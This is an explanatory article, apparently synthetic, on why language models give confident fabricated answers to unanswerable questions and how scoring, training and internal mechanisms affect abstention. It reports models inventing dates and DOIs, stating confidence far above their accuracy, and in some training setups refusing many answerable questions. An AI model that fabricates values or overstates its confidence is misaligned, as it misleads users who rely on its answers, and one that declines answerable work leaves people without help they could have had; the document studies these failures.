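# Why language models give confident output when no correct answer exists, and how to constrain it

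## What it means for no correct answer to exist

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and fill in databases. Most of these requests have a correct answer, but some do not, because the document omits the detail or the thing in question never existed. The right response is then to say so, but language models often give a specific value anyway. Researchers usually call this "hallucination", which covers many kinds of false output. The narrower term "fabrication" means giving a specific answer or value when the input or the world contains none. A request with no correct answer is an "unanswerable input", and a response that declines to give a value is an "abstention".

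A librarian gives a model the PDF of a Finnish report on groundwater and asks for its title, publication date, DOI and language. (A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication that always starts with "10.") The report states no date and has no DOI. The model returns the correct title and language, but it also returns a date, 15 March 2021, and a correctly formatted DOI. Nothing in the output distinguishes these two values from the correct ones.

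The report is invented, but the National Library of Finland does extract such fields from "grey literature", the reports, working papers and theses that organisations put on the web as PDFs (Suominen 2026, *AI for subject indexing and descriptive cataloguing*). The library compares its models with a baseline that leaves every field blank, which Suominen calls effective for seldom-used fields such as the DOI. For these fields, "there is none" is usually the correct answer. A made-up DOI is also hard to spot by eye. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts an identifier as fabricated if it is invalid or belongs to another work, and warns that the citation around it may still look complete.

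### Ways for an answer to be missing

The date and the DOI are missing for different reasons. The report came out on a specific day, which the text omits, but no DOI exists for it. Other requests about the same report fail in other ways.

| What is wrong | A request about the groundwater report | True response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied text lacks the field | Its publication date | Not stated |
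| The thing does not exist | Its DOI | There is none |
| The list has no valid option | Its subject, from a list of defence, tourism and banking | None of these |
| The question has a false premise | Why the ministry withdrew it, when no ministry did | Nobody withdrew it |
| The question is underspecified | Whether "the level" has risen, with no well or year named | Which well, and since when? |
| Nobody knows the fact | How many people have read it | Unknown |

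In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) similarly sorted 20 datasets by the reason a model should abstain. They distinguish underspecified questions, which could be answered with more information from the user, from questions whose answers nobody knows. For example, an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram has asked an underspecified question, because the answer depends on the dog's weight. Their list also includes subjective questions, which have several defensible answers, and stale questions, whose answers have changed since the training data was collected. They warn that the categories overlap and do not cover every case.

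What a model makes up depends on why the question has no correct answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats these failures as answers to a question the user didn't ask. The model may make up a detail missing from the context or assume an aim when the user's is unclear. If the question contains a false premise, the model may accept it as fact or answer a modified version of the question without saying so.

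Some of these gaps are much more common than others. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 questions that companies' privacy policies left unanswered. Of the relevant, well-formed questions, 95.7% were cases of what the paper calls "silence", meaning that a privacy policy could reasonably be expected to cover the point but this one did not. The same paper sampled 100 unanswerable questions from real search-engine queries and judged only 3% of them unlikely to have an answer anywhere. The sample is small, but it suggests that ordinary users encounter documents that omit the answer far more often than questions nobody can answer. The missing publication date is also a case of silence, because reports normally include one.

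Whether a field counts as empty also depends on what the librarian wants. *MOLE* (2025), a dataset of metadata from scientific papers, records each field's value along with a 1 or 0 for whether the paper itself contains it. A dataset's licence may be absent from the paper but present on a web page it links to. A model that supplies the licence from memory could name the right one and still be wrong about what the paper contains. For the groundwater report, assume the librarian wants the date as stated in the report, so the true response is "not stated", even if a website somewhere has the date.

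This differs from ignorance, where a correct answer exists but the model never learned it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A wrong birthday looks just like a fabricated publication date, but a search can correct the birthday. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models with search tools got 75.5% of DOIs right, compared with 16–20% in earlier work, a gain the paper attributes to the tools. A search can't find a DOI that nobody registered. At best it returns nothing, and the model still has to report that.

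One record can contain both problems. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) had the model gpt-4.1-mini reconstruct database entries for philosophers. For Kuno Fischer, it gave a birth date of 22 April 1824, while the database Wikidata gives 23 July. It also listed Hegel and Kant as influences, a field Wikidata leaves empty. The scoring counts both names as errors, but a German philosopher born in 1824 was almost certainly influenced by both men, so an empty database field is weak evidence that no correct answer exists.

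Models may even handle questions about things that don't exist better than questions about obscure things that do. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask models about invented artworks and papers and about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and struggled with the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that real but obscure items appear in the training data just enough to lead models to guess.

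### Why some token always comes out

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, set out generation as a loop. Software first cuts the input into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns every token into a list of numbers. The network processes these and gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the version in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, with *z(w)* for the score of token *w*, it reads:

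$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, which spreads the probabilities out when high and concentrates them on the most probable tokens when low. The software then picks either the most probable token ("greedy" decoding) or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities ("sampling"). It appends that token to the text and repeats the loop until it picks a special token that ends the response.

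This loop has no step for leaving a blank. The exponential of any score is positive, so every token receives some probability, and one is selected each round. Even an empty answer requires selecting the ending token first. The model therefore has to generate "Unknown" as text, like any other answer. To count abstentions, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) compiled a list of twelve phrasings, including "N/A", "IDK" and "None of the above choices". Probability is divided among all these phrasings as well as the dates.

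In a made-up example, the model has reached the date field of the groundwater record, and only four tokens have a real chance: null (the value a data format uses for an empty field), with a score of 2.0; 2021, with 1.7; 2022, with 1.6; and 2020, with 1.2. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 35%, 26%, 23% and 16%. Greedy decoding returns null, which is correct. Sampling returns a year about 65% of the time, even though null is the most likely single token. If the score for null were 0.4 lower, greedy decoding would also return a year, 2021.

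The early tokens matter most because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Once the model has written "10.", the start of a DOI, more digits are by far the most likely continuation, and "unknown" has almost no chance of following. Some systems also use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a required format and can rule out null from the start.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its weights slightly after each wrong prediction. The model learns facts this way, and also habits of form, such as putting a date after the words "Published on". Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and earn rewards, partly through pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce such a pair for the question "What is malaria?".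 The preferred response gives a definition, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible because malaria has a definition. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and grading together favour guessing well beyond such cases.

### Three meanings of "confident"

An answer may be called confident because its tone is assertive, because its tokens had a high probability, or because the model gives a high number when a user asks how sure it is. These are separate measurements, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) records all three, plus how often repeated runs agree. In the librarian's case, "The report was published on 15 March 2021" is assertive, but the year may have had a probability of 26%, and the model may still give its confidence as 95%.

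A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the probability it assigns to its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option. On individual questions the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Their average gap was 0.287, against 0.191 for models without that tuning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports wider gaps, with stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions.

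Tone is not a reliable guide either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that hedged or assertive wording may reflect a learned style of communication. Studies disagree on whether token probability or the model's stated confidence number is the better signal, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which one does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

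Zhang and colleagues compute probability over the listed options only, which is reasonable when one of them is right. If the options for the groundwater report are defence, tourism and banking, none is right, but the three probabilities still sum to one. Tourism could score 90% only because it fits less badly than the other two.

### Two opposite errors

A model can go wrong by answering or by declining to answer.

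| | A correct answer is available | No correct answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a value | Correct answer, or an ordinary mistake | Fabrication |
| The model abstains | False abstention | Correct abstention |

The word "available" matters because a model that never learned a fact has good reason to decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model's extra guessing came with two more percentage points of accuracy and 49 more of error, so most of the newer model's abstentions probably took the place of wrong answers.

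Making a model abstain more often can remove correct answers. Suppose a developer raises the score for null on every request. The model will then return null more often for reports without a date, but also for reports with the date buried in a footer on page 38. Unless the model already scores null much higher for the undated reports than for those with hard-to-find dates, some correct dates will be lost along with the fabricated ones.

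Benchmarks show that models that abstain more often can hallucinate less, but may also decline questions they could have answered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.80% of the test subjects, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30.00%, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. Three other models in the same test declined roughly half of the questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a factual task on which the model with the lowest hallucination rate, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructing GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was lacking reduced its hallucination rate to 0% on a 50-item test, but the model also abstained on 10% of the answerable items.

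How much a model loses by abstaining more varies, though. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) gave models a mix of solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems, with prompts that hinted increasingly strongly that some had no solution. The models abstained more on the unsolvable problems as the hints grew stronger, but rarely abstained on the solvable ones at any point. They could evidently tell the two groups apart, and a model that can do so loses little by abstaining more.

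Output in the wrong language, which researchers call language confusion, is a third kind of error. If the librarian asks in English for a one-line summary in English and the model writes it in Finnish, a correct answer existed and the model could have produced it. A survey cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) would class this as a failure of faithfulness to the instructions rather than an error about the world. As with the invented date, the model departs from a stated constraint without signalling it. This error is easier to catch, however, because output language is among the constraints that Jurafsky and Martin say a program can check automatically.

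## How training and grading reward a guess

One prominent explanation of fabrication is that pretraining leaves a model unable to tell some true statements from false ones, and the tests developers use afterwards give no credit for answering "I don't know". Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech made this argument in a September 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which adds experiments on newer models.

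### Generating text and judging it

The first half of the argument connects generating valid text with deciding whether a given text is valid. The proof shows that if a pretrained model's probabilities are a poor guide to validity, the model must also generate many errors.

It starts from a finite collection of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is one of the preprint's valid examples, and so is "I don't know Zdan's birthday". The yes-or-no test takes half its examples from the kind of text the model is learning to imitate, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. It picks the other half at random from the errors. The language model itself acts as the judge. Any text to which it gives a probability above a cutoff counts as "valid", and everything else counts as "error". The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The bound is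 then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where

- err is the probability that the model generates an error;
- err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is the share of the yes-or-no test that the model gets wrong;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors;
- δ is the difference between the model and the training distribution in how much probability lies above the cutoff.

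The factor of 2 comes from comparing each mistake on the test with what the model would generate. If the model gives an error a probability above the cutoff, it generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|. This is more than twice the error's share of the test, which is 1/(2|E|) because the errors split half the test equally. If the model gives some valid texts too little probability, they fall below the cutoff. When δ is small, the model's total probability below the cutoff is about the same as the training distribution's. At most |V| valid texts are below the cutoff, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors make up the rest.

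For example, suppose a model has learned nothing about the birthdays of a group of people and gives each of 365 dates equal probability for every person. Every date falls just below the cutoff, so the model classifies every statement as an error. This is correct for all the false dates but wrong for all the true ones, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is one half. There are 364 false dates for each true one, and δ is zero because nothing lies above the cutoff. The error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

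Pretraining tends to make δ small, which is a weak form of calibration. If the model gave the texts above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training searches for such improvements.

The bound allows a model to make no errors if its δ is large. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it matches the training text badly. The preprint therefore rejects the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The bound matters for models fresh from pretraining because they fit their data well, but post-training can move a model away from that fit.

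### Facts that appear only once

The bound predicts more errors when the yes-or-no question is harder. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn from examples. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the contrasting example of sorting pet photos by the animals' birthdays, which follow no pattern, so even an advanced algorithm would always make errors.

For arbitrary facts like these, the proof turns a simple count into an estimate of the error rate. A question is a "singleton" if its answer appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

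$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday in a fixed format. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, then by the preprint's estimate a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That estimate leaves out the formula's smaller terms. With those terms included and δ set to zero, the minimum is 18.9% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million.

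The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample belong to people who appear in it only once, about a fifth of any further birthdays will probably belong to people who don't appear in it at all. A calibrated model produces birthdays for such people, and it has to invent the dates. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem, because the theorem already covers training data that includes them.

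The evidence partly fits the theorem. Models seldom err on country capitals or Einstein's birthday, which appear many times in training data, and Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship. Academic references fit less well. A published work usually appears on several web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few references should be singletons, yet models are notorious for making them up. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are simply less reliable than databases at storing titles.

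They call this second cause a poor model, and the preprint illustrates it with letter counting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, correctly counted one. An invented DOI for a real, well-known article probably has the same cause. The theory allows for such cases but doesn't predict how often they occur.

### Why a guess pays

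Post-training could teach a model to abstain on the birthdays it doesn't know, but this happens less than it should because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

The preprint examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, algorithms and models, so the scores can influence a model even if nobody trains it on the test questions.

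An old remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention scores 0, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then fares as follows:

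| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the 60% answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) The preprint also recommends that benchmarks state the penalty in the question, so that a model can be more cautious when the penalty is higher.

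The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made far more errors. With one point deducted per error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

A model that abstains more may know just as much as one that abstains less. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison in 2026, they added a version in which they told both models to give their best guess because there was no penalty for errors.

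| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. This suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

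The same paper shows how grading by accuracy can discourage developers from adopting a fix. The researchers had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When each error lost a point, all four models scored higher with the fix.

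### How recent models trade accuracy against abstention

Some public leaderboards now deduct points for errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty of 1 in the table above. When the first version launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 on v1.1, which is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

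Much of that improvement comes from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and partly answers or declines the other 9%. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of its responses that are not correct. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest such share, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next at 8%, and on an earlier version of the leaderboard Artificial Analysis listed the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%. A model can do well on this measure by rarely answering. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

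Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but its net score was 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Where the theory stops

The once-seen theorem assumes that every question has one correct answer, which the model may or may not have met in training, so it does not fit the groundwater report's missing DOI or date. The report has no DOI for the model to have met, and the model can check for a date in the report itself without relying on memory. Checking whether a document states a date is more like spelling than like recalling a birthday, because one rule works even for documents the model has never seen. A model that has learned this rule should score well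 on the yes-or-no test, and the bound then permits a low error rate. If the model still fabricates a date, the error has another cause. The preprint lists several, including poor models and requests that differ from the training data, but gives no estimate for extraction.

The grading argument, which proves that abstaining always loses, also assumes that every question has some other response that earns the point. A metadata extraction test whose answer key contains nulls breaks this assumption. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a report having no date and 30% to its best guess at the year. Answering null then earns 0.5 points on average and answering with the year earns 0.3, so null already scores higher under plain accuracy.

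Such a key rewards a model for reporting an absence, but it gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. If the model instead gives a 30% chance to "no date" and 45% to 2021, answering 2021 has the higher expected accuracy, although it would be wrong more often than right. A developer who wants a null in this case still needs a penalty for errors. General-purpose tests also rarely have a null as the correct answer. BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, often has "unknown" as the correct answer, but it appears on a safety leaderboard separate from the main capability rankings.

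Grading could still cause fabrication in extraction if models carry over a habit of answering from other tasks. The preprint offers no direct evidence for this, since it surveys incentives and does not train models under different scoring rules. Some comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, in which Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. All the training problems had solutions. Afterwards every model declined fewer unanswerable questions, both in mathematics and in SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% after. Rewarding answers in one subject therefore made models answer too readily in another. The researchers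 did not test whether the same training makes a model invent publication dates.

Another objection, raised in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that negative marking is not a new idea. OpenAI agrees that exams have long used it, but replies that it wants to change the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing. This answers the objection, but it is unclear whether the companies that run leaderboards will agree to the change.

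*Innovation* (2026) raises the more technical objection that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, the source of the once-seen result, defines a fact as anything in the training distribution. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by producing a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 preprint avoids this problem by sorting texts into valid and erroneous from the start. Because it assumes error-free training text, a factual error can't appear in that text either, so the bound covers both definitions.

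The paper acknowledges some limits. Real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers and requests for clarification. The paper's argument about search is stronger, because accuracy grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing.

Other researchers focus on different causes. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) traces the problem to storing facts in as little space as possible. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) deals with models that hallucinate answers they can decode, a failure that a count of rare facts would not predict. The statistical argument also does little to explain answers in the wrong language. Matching the language of a request is a regular pattern, so by that argument, a well-trained model should learn it.

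### Training a model to abstain

If rewards can teach a model to guess, they should also be able to teach it to stop guessing. Early attempts used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. *R-Tuning* (2023) fine-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its main version kept the correct answer to every training question and added an expression of certainty or doubt. A variant taught the models to refuse outright. They refused unanswerable questions at an extremely high rate, while models given ordinary fine-tuning refused at a low rate.

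Training a model to abstain can also greatly reduce how many questions it answers correctly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built their own version of R-Tuning for comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". Without retrieved documents, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave fewer wrong answers on average over four sets of factual questions (33.5%, down from 53.1%), but also fewer correct ones (19.9%, down from 32.1%). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untuned model solved 83.0% of questions, while the fine-tuned model solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned to say "I don't know" to many questions it could have answered.

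Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of having it copy fixed ones. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their mathematics problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a number that the solution needs. A correct answer scored 1 point and anything else scored 0, with "I don't know" counted as the correct answer to an unanswerable problem.

After training on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 2% of the unanswerable test problems to 90%, and from 9% to 99% on the factual questions in SelfAware. Its accuracy dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture declined just 1% of the unanswerable test problems, and learned to abstain only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. When they made up 50%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's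 average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

The 99% figure should be read with caution because all the SelfAware questions in the test were unanswerable and nearly all the answerable benchmarks were mathematics. A model that declined every factual question would have done just as well. The training data also contained mistakes. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% failed their criteria. Training on any that still had a solution would have taught the model to abstain when it should have answered.

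Wei and colleagues instead scored a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. Their training method samples a group of responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a group contains only errors and one abstention. If both kinds of response score −1, training favors neither. With separate scores, the abstention is above the average and becomes more likely. If a group has more correct answers than errors, the average is above 0 and abstention becomes less likely. Training therefore favors abstention only when fewer than half of the attempted answers are correct, which is the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 implies.

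The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents, averaged over the same four sets of questions. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
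| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored separately | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The last two rows use the same model and training questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of grading. Scoring abstentions as errors eliminated them, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Scoring them separately reduced wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and correct answers by 7.8. Some of the lost correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, so the 7.8-point drop probably overstates how much usable knowledge the model withheld. The caution also carried over to mathematics better than R-Tuning's did. On GSM8K, the model trained with separate scores abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

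A developer can set the level of caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If an error costs 1 point and an abstention earns *a*, answering pays when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, the question set they had used for training:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
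| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. The second increase is a net loss if the penalty for an error equals the credit for a correct answer, and a net gain if the penalty is three times as large.

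## How a model settles internally whether to answer or abstain

When a model fabricates an answer, it may have failed to detect that the question has none, or it may have detected this internally and answered anyway. The first failure calls for better reading or more knowledge, and the second for a better way of turning an existing signal into an abstention. Researchers can tell the two apart to some extent because the weights of many models are public, so anyone can record the numbers inside such a model as it processes a question and change them to see what happens.

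In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that lacks the answer, and those in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing. SQuAD 2.0 is the closest to a groundwater report with no date.

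### Measuring the lean towards an answer

Just before a model writes its first token, every token in its vocabulary has a logit. Nguyen and colleagues drew up a list of 17 tokens that begin an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Unknown", "Cannot" and the "I" of "I don't know". They count every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the highest logit among the answering tokens (*C*) minus the highest among the abstaining ones (*A*):

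$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

The model leans towards answering when the margin is positive and towards abstaining when it is negative. In the paper's first example, Qwen 3.5 4B has a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question from KUQ. At a temperature of 1, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so the top answering token is about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one (*e*<sup>3.25</sup> ≈ 25.8).

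Although the margin is based on only one token, its sign matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then abstained. The measure would need adapting for the librarian's metadata record, because the record might open with a bracket and "null" isn't on the list of 17. A researcher would have to calculate the margin when the model reaches the date field.

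To test whether the margin reflects answerability, the paper uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC averaged 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, and ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue. The models' internal states therefore carry information about answerability, but 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more.

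The models may not have registered the problem in every one of those cases. An AUROC of 0.811 means that when an answerable question is paired with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable one has the higher margin about one time in five, and for some of these there may have been no usable signal. The models also erred in the other direction, leaning towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. A general bias towards answering can't explain the errors on both datasets, because the models wrongly leaned towards answering more often than towards abstaining on SQuAD 2.0 (39% against 22%), but less often on MuSiQue (10% against 42%).

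### Dividing the margin among the model's parts

These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model calculates the logits from that total.

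Because the total is a sum, the margin is one too:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Here *v<sub>k</sub>* is the contribution of component *k*, a single attention head or MLP. Positive values favour answering and negative values favour abstaining. The term κ is the combined contribution of the input embedding and fixed biases. The split treats the model's final rescaling step as constant, which is a standard simplification.

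A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters to the decision, since it might push equally hard on every question. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each candidate component a gate, a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and left the model's own weights alone. They set the gates in three steps:

1. Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
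2. Starting from the result, continue with added pressure to open every gate. A component whose gate stays shut gets the label "abstention-promoting".
3. Return to the result of step 1 and add pressure to close every gate instead. A component whose gate stays open gets the label "commitment-promoting".

Components whose gates simply follow the pressure make little difference. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times per model and kept the components that received the same label at least eight times. These make up the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs. Their contributions alone give the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

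The two labels can mislead because they are based on how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, which may not match the direction in which it pushes. In the paper's own example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because shutting it off helps most on unanswerable questions, where the margin should be low.

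### Early commitment and late correction

Adding up the contributions layer by layer shows when the decision forms. On unanswerable questions, the running total stays above zero, which favours answering, through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ends up abstaining. After that, the total drops sharply below zero if the model abstains. If the model answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then falls too little to change the result. Commitment-promoting components also tend to come earlier, outnumbering abstention-promoting ones by 2.5 to 1 on average in the first 70% of the layers.

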